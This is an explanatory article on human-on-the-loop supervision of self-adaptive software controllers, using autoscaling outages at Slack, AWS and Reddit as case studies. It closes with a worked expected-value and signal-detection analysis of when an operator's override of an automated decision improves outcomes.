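# Human-on-the-loop oversight of self-adaptive systems: when an operator should override an automated controller

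## What is a self-adaptive system, and what does it mean for a person to be on the loop?

A self-adaptive system is software that changes its own configuration or behaviour at run time to keep meeting its goals. For example, a cloud service may start extra servers when traffic rises, and a network of battery-powered sensors may turn up its radio power when interference gets worse. The motive is largely to save labour, because software that runs under uncertain conditions needs frequent adjustment. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes how that work becomes slow and costly for people as the software grows more complex.

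In many systems that adjust themselves, an operator still supervises the automation and has the authority to step in. Researchers call this arrangement "human on the loop", and in it the automation acts by default. With a "human in the loop", the process waits until a person approves, decides or acts. The choice between the two arrangements determines how much of the operator's time the system takes and which mistakes get through.

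### The system and its controller

*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) defines a self-adaptive system by two widely accepted principles. First, viewed from the outside, the system reaches its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human help. Second, it has two distinct parts internally. The managed system does the work that users want done. The managing system, or controller, monitors the managed system and its surroundings and decides on changes to it.

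One example is a network of wireless sensors that send readings to a central gateway. The sensors have three power settings, and more power means fewer lost packets but shorter battery life. When the network carries 5 packets a second and interference is low, the controller picks the minimum setting, and the batteries last five to eight years. If demand rises to 20 packets a second, the controller switches to medium, and the batteries last three to five years. Under heavy interference it switches to maximum, and they last one to three years. In a conventional system, an operator would make each of these changes by hand.

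The most common use of self-adaptation in industry is scaling computing capacity. Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, asked practitioners to describe a self-adaptive system they had worked on, and 33 of the 99 descriptions were of automatic scaling. Researchers have built several test versions of automatically scaled web services, including a simulator called SWIM. A load balancer spreads a website's incoming requests over a pool of servers. When traffic rises, the controller can start another server. It can also lower a "dimmer", a setting for the share of responses that include optional content such as advertisements.

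The standard model of a controller, which IBM introduced in the 2000s, is MAPE-K: monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge. On the web service, one pass through it goes like this:

- **Monitor.** The controller collects the response time, the rate of incoming requests and the load on each server.
- **Analyse.** It compares those measurements with the system's goals. In the SWIM experiments in *POLARIS* (2025), a simple reactive script treated any response time above 0.75 seconds as a reason to act.
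- **Plan.** It chooses a change. The same script started an extra server if one was available and otherwise lowered the dimmer. More elaborate controllers estimate the outcome of many options and pick the best.
- **Execute.** It sends the commands that start the server or reset the dimmer.

All four steps use the knowledge store, which holds information such as the current goals, the capacity of a server and the time a new server needs to start. The cycle then repeats, with measurements that include the effects of the last change. Each cycle ends in an adaptation decision, which may be to leave the system as it is. A wrong decision to do nothing can be harder for an operator to notice because no change appears on the screen.

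A reactive controller acts only after the site has become slow, whereas a proactive one forecasts the traffic and acts beforehand. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation*, use model predictive control, in which the controller plans a sequence of future changes, carries out only the first, then plans again from fresh measurements. This helps most where changes are slow to take effect, but it requires more computation and more complicated logic. A proactive controller may also start a server while every gauge looks normal, and an operator who cannot see the forecast has little basis for judging that decision.

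MAPE-K has stayed in use through several generations of techniques. Researchers are now putting large language models into controllers, and the survey *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) still uses MAPE-K to classify that work.

### Utility and latency

An extra server makes the site faster and more expensive to run. To weigh one against the other, many controllers use utility, a single number that scores how well the system meets its weighted goals. Ghahremani and Giese (2021), in *Hybrid Planning with Receding Horizon*, give a full formula for Znn.com, a simulated news site with a load balancer and an adjustable pool of servers:

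$$U = \sum_{\text{clients}} 0.4\,u_R \;+\; \sum_{\text{servers}} \left(0.2\,u_Q + 0.1\,u_U - 0.3\,u_C\right)$$

The response-time score $u_R$ equals $1 - RT/90$, where $RT$ is a client's wait in seconds. The site abandons a request after 90 seconds. The other terms are content quality ($u_Q$, which is 0, 0.5 or 1), the share of a server's capacity in use ($u_U$) and the server's running cost ($u_C$).

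Suppose an extra server would cut a client's wait from 45 seconds to 9. That client's $u_R$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to utility. If the server has a cost score of 1, it subtracts 0.3. Leaving quality and utilisation aside, adding the server raises total utility if at least two clients gain that much. If the weight on cost were doubled, at least four clients would need to gain that much.

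The right decision depends on weights that people chose, and those weights can go out of date. Chen and colleagues describe an automated room where extreme weather makes comfort matter more than the energy bill. Their controller updates its own weights when this happens. A controller that can't do this can maximise its utility perfectly and still do something its owners would reject.

Latency is the delay between starting an action and seeing its effect. In SWIM, a new server takes 60 seconds to come into service. *Addressing Tactic Volatility in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Evolved Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) reports that this can take several minutes on real cloud platforms. The dimmer works almost at once. Removing a server is also quick, and *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties* (2020) treats the delay as negligible in its example, a simple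 auction website. A controller with the wrong latency figure wastes money, for instance by keeping servers running longer than the traffic requires.

Latency also misleads the operator. Suppose traffic doubles at noon, and ten seconds later the controller detects the slowdown and starts a server, which will be ready at 12:01:10. At 12:00:40, the operator sees a slow site and a controller that seems to have failed to fix it, although the controller made the correct decision and the new server will be ready in 30 seconds. If the operator now starts another server by hand, it will be ready at 12:01:40 and may well add cost without being needed.

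### What happens if the person does nothing?

Researchers on self-adaptive systems usually distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by the operator's task. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes a human in the loop as one who helps to carry out the controller's functions, and a human on the loop as one who observes the running system and acts only when needed. Some cases could fit either description, such as an operator who reads and approves every planned change.

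In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) offer a sharper test by asking what the process would do without the person. A human is in the loop (a "gate") if no decision can take effect without that human's contribution, and on the loop (a "switch") if the process produces its decisions unaided but the human can prevent, modify or override them. An operator whose sign-off the system requires is therefore in the loop, even if signing off is routine, while an operator who reads the same changes just as carefully but whose approval isn't required is on the loop.

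Suppose the web service's controller detects a surge in traffic at lunchtime, while the operator is away from the desk. With a human in the loop, the controller plans an extra server but waits for approval that doesn't come, and visitors get a slow site. With a human on the loop, the controller starts the server without waiting. This does no harm if the surge is real, but if a faulty sensor reported traffic that did not exist, the service pays for an unneeded server until somebody notices. A wrong adaptation decision that the operator lets stand is a missed failure, which is the characteristic risk of having a human on the loop. Having a human in the loop delays every decision, including the good ones.

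Suppose a controller makes 600 adaptation decisions a day and an operator needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours, or two and a half eight-hour shifts. A decision would arrive every 2.4 minutes on average, so a queue would form during busy periods. Even without a queue, a visitor caught in a surge would wait three minutes for relief instead of one. If the controller instead acted by default and flagged the 3% of decisions that look doubtful, the operator would review 18 decisions a day, which would take 36 minutes.

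The other 582 decisions go ahead without the operator reading them. Suppose 12 of the day's decisions are wrong and the flags catch nine of them. Three bad decisions still go through, even if the operator judges every flagged case correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad decision does and how well the flags work. It obviously is if the mistake leaves a server running an hour too long, but it might not be if the mistake takes the whole site down.

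Out of the loop, nothing the person does can alter the decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux mention a car's emergency braking, which is over before anyone could correct it. They point out that people can still influence such a process from a distance, by setting its limits in advance or by reading the logs afterwards and adjusting it, and they count both as forms of being on the loop. Neither can rescue a particular decision, though. Only an operator who is watching at the time can perform an override, meaning an intervention that cancels or replaces one adaptation decision. (Interventions in general run from a brief pause to a full takeover.)

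Human factors researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the two senses to two loops, one that carries information and one that carries control. A person can have either without the other. For example, an operator might have a live dashboard but no stop button, or have a stop button but have stopped following events an hour ago.

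### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

The idea of a person on the loop is much older than self-adaptive software. It comes from supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine that runs its own control loop. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms and sensors, and examined how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Their work produced a ten-level scale, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides and acts without regard to the human.

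Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined this by letting the level differ between four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These closely match monitor, analyse, plan and execute. A designer can therefore fully automate monitoring of the web service and still keep a person at the planning step. The paper also warns that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it, which matters for an operator whose only remaining job is to watch.

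Baum and Laux find a break in the scale between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, so it does nothing if the human doesn't respond. At level 6, the computer goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

Wilson and colleagues object to the loop metaphor. They note that in early diagrams of supervisory control, the loop was a real circuit in which signals flowed from sensors to a controller and instructions flowed back to the machinery. An algorithm that scores job applicants has no such return path, and they argue that describing it as having a "human in the loop" mostly serves to make the product sound safe. The objection has less force for self-adaptive systems, because a controller that starts a server and then measures the new response time is a feedback loop in the original sense, and the operator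 has a definite place outside it. Their concern about making products sound safe still applies, because the label alone doesn't specify what the operator can see or when an intervention would still have any effect.

### What practitioners want

*Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) uses the answers of 113 practitioners, from an earlier stage of the industry survey, to recommend what research test systems should offer. Support for humans on the loop is one of the guidelines it classes as required. According to the paper, industry prefers people to supervise adaptation because they would become a bottleneck if they were involved all the time. Their supervision is meant to keep the automation trustworthy and prevent people from misusing or abandoning it.

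This is the researchers' interpretation of written comments, which 20 conference participants had turned into draft guidelines in working sessions. They do not report how many practitioners asked for it. The full survey, which gathered 184 responses between late 2020 and mid-2022, has firmer figures on current practice. Of the 100 respondents who had worked with self-adaptive systems, 47 reported a mixture of semi-automated and fully automated solutions, 31 reported semi-automated ones, 19 reported fully automated ones, and one of the remaining three wrote "fully-automated till first incident".

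When asked how they made sure they could trust their systems, practitioners named extensive testing 58 times, run-time monitoring and alerting 27 times, and human supervision 22 times. One respondent, faced with more data than staff could process, wrote that "People get to be the bottleneck for throughput". Another complained that people do not trust automation enough and want to stay in the loop. Fewer than one in five respondents had handed the job over completely, but the researchers recruited through their own networks, so the proportions may not hold for industry as a whole. "Semi-automated" could also mean either that a person approves changes or that they only supervise them.

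More recent interviews suggest that many organisations treat the two arrangements as stages. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all the interviewees described human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to human on the loop. One, from the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and would gradually take them out of it as confidence in the system grew. Another, who works on defence surveillance, cannot do this because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do.

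### Loose terms and mixed systems

Authors use "in the loop" and "on the loop" in different ways, and Baum and Laux call the terminology "vexingly ambiguous". They observe that computer scientists apply "human in the loop" both to a person who labels training examples for a learning system and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the phrase when AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, which most writers on self-adaptive systems would call "on the loop". *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, adds "over the loop", for an operator with strategic oversight but little fine control, and "beside the loop", for one who works in partnership with the system.

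A single label rarely fits a whole system, even when the terms are settled. Baum and Laux describe an automated car whose driver has several roles in a single journey. The car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency, it brakes without giving the driver a chance to intervene, although the driver may be able to adjust the braking system's sensitivity beforehand.

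The web service could divide its decisions in a similar way. The controller might reset the dimmer every few seconds within limits the operator set in advance, start servers while the operator watches, and wait for approval before spending beyond the monthly budget. The operator's role also depends on whether the controller waits for a response to each flagged decision. If it acts while the operator is still reading, the operator is on the loop for all 600 of the day's decisions. If it waits, the operator is in the loop for the 18 flagged ones, and the site will again be slow if a flag goes unanswered at lunchtime.

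## What can an operator contribute that the controller cannot?

An operator who reads the same measurements as the controller and pursues the same goals will usually reach the same decision, only later. To improve on the controller, the operator has to contribute something the controller's calculation left out. *Enhancing Human-in-the-Loop Adaptive Systems through Digital Twins and VR Interfaces* (Yigitbas, Karakaya and colleagues, 2021) lists four roles a person can take, drawn from earlier research: sensor, actuator, decision-maker and source of knowledge.

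Some of the clearest cases come from companies' accounts of their own outages. These accounts are good evidence of what intervention can do, but they describe days when people had to step in, so they don't reliably show how often it helps.

### Missing facts, outdated models and bad readings

On January 4, 2021, the first Monday after the holidays, the workplace messaging service Slack went down. Its traffic is low over the holidays. When people return to work, their apps start with empty caches and download more than usual, so the service goes overnight from its quietest time of the year to one of its busiest days. Slack's own servers had always scaled up fast enough for this. Amazon's cloud division runs the network hubs that connect them and scales those hubs automatically, but this time the hubs scaled too slowly and began to lose data. People could have predicted the surge from the calendar.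 Amazon's engineers eventually added capacity by hand, and Slack's staff set a reminder to request it in advance after the next holiday season.

This kind of knowledge helps only if the operator knows roughly how large the surge will be and acts early enough to allow for latency. The operator also needs to know whether the controller's forecast already includes the event, or the system will prepare for it twice.

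During the same outage, Slack's autoscaler, the controller that adds and removes servers, treated low processor use as a sign of spare capacity. But the processors were idle because they were waiting for replies over the failing network. The autoscaler removed servers when the site needed them, including some that engineers had logged into to investigate the fault, so the engineers disabled the removals. The autoscaler's other signal, the share of worker threads in use, soon indicated a shortage of servers, and the autoscaler tried to add 1,200 in 14 minutes. This overloaded the service that prepares new servers, so the site was not properly usable again until about 9:15 that morning, more than two hours after it went down. Disabling the removals preserved capacity but could not by itself restore the site. To intervene, the engineers had to know what low processor use normally indicates and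 why it did not indicate that during the outage.

A controller's readings are sometimes wrong. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how, in October 2025, automatic health checks failed on load-balancing equipment that was working normally, because the checking system had brought new servers into service before their network settings reached them. Healthy equipment dropped out of service and came back as the results alternated between pass and fail, and an automatic failover then removed more of it. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the failover, which returned the healthy equipment to service and resolved the connection errors.

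The engineers needed independent evidence that the equipment was healthy, because if it had really failed, their intervention would have sent traffic to dead machines. Operators also need independent evidence when an attacker feeds false readings to a controller, and that evidence must come from a source the attacker cannot tamper with.

The outage had started with a fault inside the automation. One component planned which load balancers should receive traffic for DynamoDB, a database service, and three copies of another component carried out the plans. One copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which left the database's address record empty and blocked all later updates, so the automation could not repair the record. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the faulty record and more than two and a half hours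 to restore it fully, so even when only a person can fix a problem, the fix may be slow.

### Changed goals, physical work and responsibility

Later in the same outage, AWS was short of servers for Lambda, its service for running customers' code on request. Staff delayed work that could wait so that requests needing an immediate answer came first, then cleared the backlog once capacity returned. To change priorities like this, an operator has to know which work can wait, for how long, and how the backlog will affect the system afterwards.

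Goals can also change gradually while a system is running. *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "hard ethics", meaning laws and established social norms, from "soft ethics", the moral preferences of individuals and groups, and both can shift during operation. A controller can reweight its own goals when its designers foresaw the circumstances, as with an automated room that puts comfort first in extreme weather. But a new privacy law affects the software only when somebody translates it into a goal or a limit, and that person must understand both the law and the utility function.

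Other remedies require a person to do something physical. In *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a smart home that keeps its rooms warm by running a heater automatically but relies on someone to open or close the windows. That person needs to know which window to close and when. The controller needs to register that the window has been closed, or it may go on heating a room with the window open.

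An operator may also be needed, even if intervening does not raise utility, because someone must answer for choices between competing interests. Boltz and colleagues discuss DAiSY, a robot that collects vital signs and other information from patients arriving at an emergency department and passes it to a system that makes triage decisions. Seeing one patient sooner can delay another. The software might rank patients as well as any clinician, but a patient harmed by the ranking cannot hold software accountable. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* uses the term "responsibility gap" for the difficulty of dividing accountability between operators, developers and machines as decisions become more autonomous. An operator can take on that accountability only if they have real authority over the decision and know enough about the patients and the rules to justify it.

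### Forms of intervention and what they do to the controller

Suppose the web service has eight servers at 12:50, and its controller is about to remove two because traffic is light. The operator knows that a marketing email will go out at 1:00 and bring a surge.

The operator could pause the controller for half an hour, which would keep all eight servers but also stop the controller from responding to anything else, such as a server crash. A veto cancels only the planned removal, but the controller stays active and will probably plan the same removal at the next cycle if traffic is still light. Replacing the decision has the same weakness. If the operator orders two extra servers instead, the next cycle begins with ten lightly loaded servers, and the controller may remove four.

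Changing a limit avoids this. If the operator sets a minimum of ten servers until 3:00, the controller can add more but cannot undo the operator's preparation. Changing a goal, for instance by lowering the weight on cost, leaves the controller more freedom but makes its response harder to predict. The operator could also switch the controller to a mode in which it adds servers but never removes them, much as Slack's engineers did. That protects capacity, but costs will build up if nobody switches the mode back. In a full takeover, the operator makes every decision, which at 600 a day is about 25 an hour. When the controller resumes, it starts from a configuration it didn't plan.

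A controller other than the one an operator is dealing with may reverse the operator's change. In August 2016, the online forum Reddit went down for over an hour during an upgrade (The Register, 2016). Engineers were migrating ZooKeeper, the system that held information about the health of Reddit's servers. According to BYU-SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, a summary of Reddit's report, they had first switched off the autoscaler because it relied on that information. A separate program, the package manager, detected the manual change to the configuration and reversed it. The autoscaler restarted, read the partly migrated data and shut down many healthy servers in 16 seconds. The engineers had good reason to switch the autoscaler off, but they also needed to know what else could switch it on, because nobody could have intervened a second time in 16 seconds.

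Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines. To avoid such conflicts, its *Add recommendation for Deployment when HPA is enabled* advises against specifying the number of running copies of a program where an autoscaler manages that number. An operator who wants more copies can raise the autoscaler's minimum instead. According to the same documentation, an operator who has deactivated the autoscaler can reactivate it by accident, because adjusting the desired number of copies by hand turns it back on.

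Setting a goal can also be quicker than taking over. Yigitbas and colleagues asked 14 people wearing virtual-reality headsets to sort three coloured cubes with a robot arm. Each person did the task once by steering a virtual copy of the arm and once by moving virtual cubes to their target positions and letting a planner work out the arm's movements. Among the 13 who finished, setting the goal took 112 seconds on average, compared with 173 for steering, and ten were faster with the goal. The real arm placed 34 of 42 cubes correctly from goals and 31 from steering, a difference too small to mean much, particularly as imprecise camera data caused some of the errors. Participants liked the freedom of steering, and some complained that the planner "appears to work magically". Because the robot waited for their approval before moving, the experiment doesn't test whether people notice when an active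 controller goes wrong.

### Herrmann's six levels

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) classifies interventions by the mental effort they take, which depends mainly on how much planning they require. Herrmann uses "intervenability" to mean a system's capacity to support such interventions through a well-designed interface.

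In this scheme, an intervention is always temporary. The automation stays active in the background and takes over again after a set time or event. Herrmann illustrates the benefit with the emergency braking assistant in trucks. Some drivers switch it off near motorway entrances, where cars pulling in ahead can trigger unwanted braking, and occasionally forget to switch it back on. A better button would suspend the assistant for a preset time and signal when it resumed. Herrmann distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration, which is a permanent change, and from an emergency stop, because the system then needs a restart.

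The scheme has one version for continuous control, such as driving, and another for separate decisions, such as whether to reorder goods. The web service's controller has features of both because it runs continuously but makes one adaptation decision at a time.

| Level | What the person does | Example on the web service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process or rejects a decision until conditions change | Suspend server removals until a network fault clears |
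| 2 | Takes detailed control for a while, or modifies one decision | Set the number of servers by hand during an upgrade |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present situation | Require at least ten servers until 3:00 |
| 4 | Changes parameters or rules to explore the effect | Lower the dimmer for an hour to see whether the site can manage with one server fewer |
| 5 | Changes parameters or rules for a future period or type of case | Schedule extra servers for the first Monday after the holidays |
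| 6 | Influences several connected processes and allows for side effects | Delay new servers for one service to leave capacity for another |

Every level has a plausible counterpart on the web service, but the order of the levels is less convincing. Level 2 covers both changing a single decision, which takes a moment, and taking over for an hour, which involves about 25 decisions. Scheduling servers for a known holiday is at level 5, yet it may be much easier than controlling the servers by hand during an outage.

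Herrmann also places the decision to intervene before the intervention, so the levels leave out the effort of deciding. On a web service, deciding is often the hard part. Suspending removals might take one click, but Slack's engineers had to decide without their usual dashboards. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test them on people. Herrmann also notes that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface to test.

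Resuming automation on a timer can also be risky. AWS's engineers kept the failover off for about four and a half hours. A half-hour timer would have switched it back on at 10:06, but the network delays behind the false health checks lasted until 10:36. An event, such as the end of those delays, is a safer trigger if the system can detect it reliably.

Herrmann's most useful advice for the web service may be to treat repeated interventions as a sign that the system needs reconfiguring. An operator who raises the minimum before every marketing email should probably connect the email schedule to the controller.

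### What language models have added

Operators have to express a new goal in a form the controller can use, and they have to understand a decision before they can correct it. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* reviews how language models could help and divides human involvement into preference acquisition, transparency and collaboration. In preference acquisition, people are mainly stakeholders whose wishes the system should satisfy. Transparency means helping them understand what the system is doing and why. In collaboration, they correct the system's work or share tasks with it.

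Researchers have used language models to turn everyday remarks into preferences that a planner can calculate with. PlanCollabNL, a system for people working alongside robots, can use a remark such as "I have back pain today" to estimate how taxing particular tasks would be for that person. In a study with 11 participants, user profiles written by language models were nearly indistinguishable from profiles written by people. The review found a gap in handling conflicting preferences, as when a user wants both low cost and high efficiency. This gap is serious for self-adaptive systems because their controllers constantly make such trade-offs.

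On transparency, the review covers explanations of code, decision-making modules and system logs. An experiment with 32 people found that a language model helped them complete programming tasks better than web searches did. Six experts, each with over ten years' experience, rated a model's explanations of log anomalies 4.42 out of 5 on average for usefulness and readability. However, the model's average F1 score for detecting anomalies was only 0.412. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and a perfect score is 1.) An operator could therefore get a clear, persuasive explanation of a fault that doesn't exist.

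AI Chains lets users edit the intermediate results of a multi-step process and compare alternatives side by side. Another method weighs the benefits of each manual correction against its drawbacks. In robotics, Attentive Support uses a language model to decide when a robot should help people and when it should stay out of their way.

Most of this work comes from neighbouring fields and dates from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well detect faults better. The larger limitation is that these studies measured things like readability and task completion, not whether an operator supervising a live self-adaptive system made better interventions.

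### The operator as a source of uncertainty

Engineers build self-adaptive systems to cope with uncertainty, and people add to it. Weyns and colleagues, reporting on a 2023 seminar of 30 researchers, list human behaviour as a source of uncertainty, along with noisy sensors and changing goals, because people may not behave as designers expect. This could be read as a reason to minimise human involvement, though they don't draw that conclusion. Engineers can test a controller on a thousand simulated surges before deploying it, whereas an operator's response may depend on training, fatigue or who is on shift. Yigitbas and colleagues cite earlier work in which the operator's mental state affected the system's performance, and conclude that designers should consider whether to involve a person at all.

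The problem may grow as self-adaptive systems spread into daily life. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* observes that research on humans on the loop commonly assumes an expert operator, but a person adjusting a smart home usually isn't one. Even a well-meant correction can cause trouble later, for example if a person enters a value that another part of the system can't handle.

One reply is that designers can estimate this uncertainty and allow for it, and researchers have built formal models of the operator for that purpose. Another is that removing people doesn't remove the uncertainty about what they want. Weyns and colleagues describe a system that handles medical prescriptions strictly in order of arrival. It is perfectly predictable, but it ignores how urgently each customer needs the medicine and would let one customer buy up much of the stock to resell. Excluding people from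 its decisions would keep it predictable but wouldn't make it fairer. Weyns and colleagues argue that people should remain in control of their lives whatever technology they use, and so need ways to intervene. Boltz and colleagues, who develop this idea into a proposed design, admit that people might not intervene when they can, or might abuse the ability to do so.

The case for minimising human involvement is strongest where the operator only supplies a fact. Engineers can connect a calendar to the controller or add a second sensor to check the first, so that nobody has to intervene for that reason again. But they can do this only for problems they have anticipated, and during the 2025 outage AWS's engineers faced a failure for which they had no established recovery procedure. The case is weakest for decisions like triage, because better measurements cannot settle whose interests should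 come first or who should answer for the result.

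## When is an override likely to improve the outcome?

An operator who knows things the controller doesn't can still make the system worse overall. They may correct one bad decision about the web service, then cancel several good ones later that week. Supervision is worthwhile only if the benefit of correct overrides outweighs the harm from mistaken ones and the burden of monitoring.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a simple criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, and the probability of a failure. An operator supervising a controller can use the same quantities to decide when to override it.

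### The expected-value rule

The rule has six quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that an adaptation decision is wrong, meaning that an available alternative would have done better.
- $h$ is the chance that the operator overrides a wrong decision.
- $f$ is the chance that the operator overrides a right one, which is a false override.
- $G$ is the average gain from overriding a wrong decision. It depends on what the operator does instead, so someone who spots errors but chooses poor remedies has a small $G$.
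- $L$ is the average loss from a false override.
- $c$ is the cost of supervision per decision.

Compared with leaving the controller alone, the average value of supervising one decision is

$$V = p\,h\,G - (1-p)\,f\,L - c$$

and supervision pays when $V$ is positive.

The figures in this example are all invented. On the web service, 12 of the controller's 600 daily decisions were wrong, so $p$ is 2%. Suppose the operator overrides 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. Correcting an error gains $100, a false override loses $20, and supervision costs 20 cents per decision (24 seconds of the operator's time at $30 an hour). On an average day, the operator gains $960 by correcting 9.6 errors and loses $588 by overriding 29.4 of the 588 right decisions. After subtracting $120 for supervision, the net gain is $252 a day, or 42 cents per decision.

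Engineers then improve the controller so that only six decisions a day are wrong. The operator, as skilled as before, corrects 4.8 of them, which gains $480. But false overrides of the 594 right decisions lose $594, and supervision costs another $120, so the service loses $234 a day, or 39 cents per decision. It would break even at a $p$ of about 1.5%, or nine wrong decisions a day.

The operator now does more harm than good, despite being no less accurate, because the controller's errors halved while the opportunities for false overrides stayed almost the same. A larger $G$ can reverse this. When $p$ is 1%, supervision pays if correcting an error gains more than $149, and when $p$ is 0.1%, the gain must exceed about $1,500. Supervising an excellent controller in this way is therefore worthwhile only if its remaining errors are expensive.

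*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people making decisions with an AI's advice. In the model, if the AI keeps improving but people's use of it doesn't, letting the AI decide alone eventually gives the best results.

### How sure does the operator need to be?

The rule for a single override is simpler. By the time the operator suspects a particular decision, the cost of watching is in the past, so $c$ drops out. Let $q$ be the probability that the decision is wrong, given everything the operator can see. An override gains $G$ with probability $q$ and loses $L$ with probability $1-q$, so it pays when $qG > (1-q)L$, which rearranges to

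$$q > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

In the example, the threshold is 20/120, or about 0.17. Correcting an error gains five times what overriding a correct decision loses, so the operator should sometimes override a decision that is probably right.

Bayes' rule gives the value of $q$ when all the operator has is a suspicion strong enough to prompt an override:

$$q = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

When $p$ is 2%, this is 0.016/(0.016 + 0.049), or about 0.25, which is above the threshold. When $p$ is 1%, it is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.0495), or about 0.14, which is below it. At 1%, about six in seven of the operator's suspicions are mistaken, and acting on them loses money on average. The base rate of errors matters as much here as the operator's skill.

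| Share of decisions that are wrong ($p$) | Value of supervision per decision | Chance that a suspicion is right | Gain per correction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +$2.85 | 46% | $29 |
| 2% | +$0.42 | 25% | $74 |
| 1% | −$0.39 | 14% | $149 |
| 0.1% | −$1.12 | 1.6% | $1,499 |

The threshold also depends on the kind of override. If suspending server removals for an hour wastes only $2 when the operator's suspicion is wrong, the threshold falls to 2/102, or about 2%. Supervision would then gain 50 cents per decision even at a $p$ of 1%. These figures assume that the suspension secures the whole $100, but in practice it may only give the operator time to find the right fix.

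Few organisations can put a dollar value on a slow website or a delayed patient, but medical statisticians have a way to compare harms without one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The owner of a web service could likewise say how likely an error would have to be before they wanted an override, and that probability would determine the ratio of $G$ to $L$.

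If the owners disagree about the threshold, the analyst can repeat the calculation over a range of thresholds. If we ignore the cost of watching, the operator in the example helps owners whose threshold is below 25% when $p$ is 2%, but only those whose threshold is below 14% when $p$ is 1%. Two owners with thresholds of 10% and 20% would both want the operator for the first controller, but only the owner with the 10% threshold would want the operator for the improved one.

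### An operator who adjusts to a better controller

The 14% is an average over strong and weak suspicions. An operator who acted only on the strong ones would make fewer false overrides but miss more errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements from ambiguous evidence, describes this trade-off. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a commuter who looks at the sky and decides whether to cycle or drive. Some skies look the same whether or not rain follows, so no rule for reading them can avoid every mistake.

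The theory separates two properties of the operator. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell wrong decisions from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the operator requires before acting. The usual measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. For the operator in the example, $d'$ is about 2.5. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives a formula for the best criterion. In the notation used here, the operator should override when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one:

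$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{L}{G}$$

$\beta^*$ is 9.8 when $p$ is 2% and 19.8 when $p$ is 1%. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the operator in the example acts at a ratio of only 2.7, which is much too quick to step in. With the best criterion for a $p$ of 1%, the operator would catch 52% of errors instead of 80%, but false overrides would fall from 5% to 0.7%. Supervision would then gain 17 cents per decision instead of losing 39, and the break-even $p$ would fall from 1.5% to about 0.65%.

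So an improving controller makes an operator harmful only if the operator doesn't become more cautious, or if so few errors remain that catching them no longer justifies monitoring. People may not adjust well. Lynn and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants did not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs.

Incentives can make this worse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out that a test that scores people only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion, and recommends also scoring false alarms. A company that investigates every outage but never checks for needless overrides gives its operators a similar incentive.

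The operator also needs a good estimate of $p$, which is hard to get when errors are rare. If nobody finds an error in $n$ independent decisions, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly $3/n$. A clean record over 200 decisions therefore shows only that $p$ is below about 1.5%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free decisions. Somebody has to check each decision properly, because an error that nobody notices is recorded as a correct decision.

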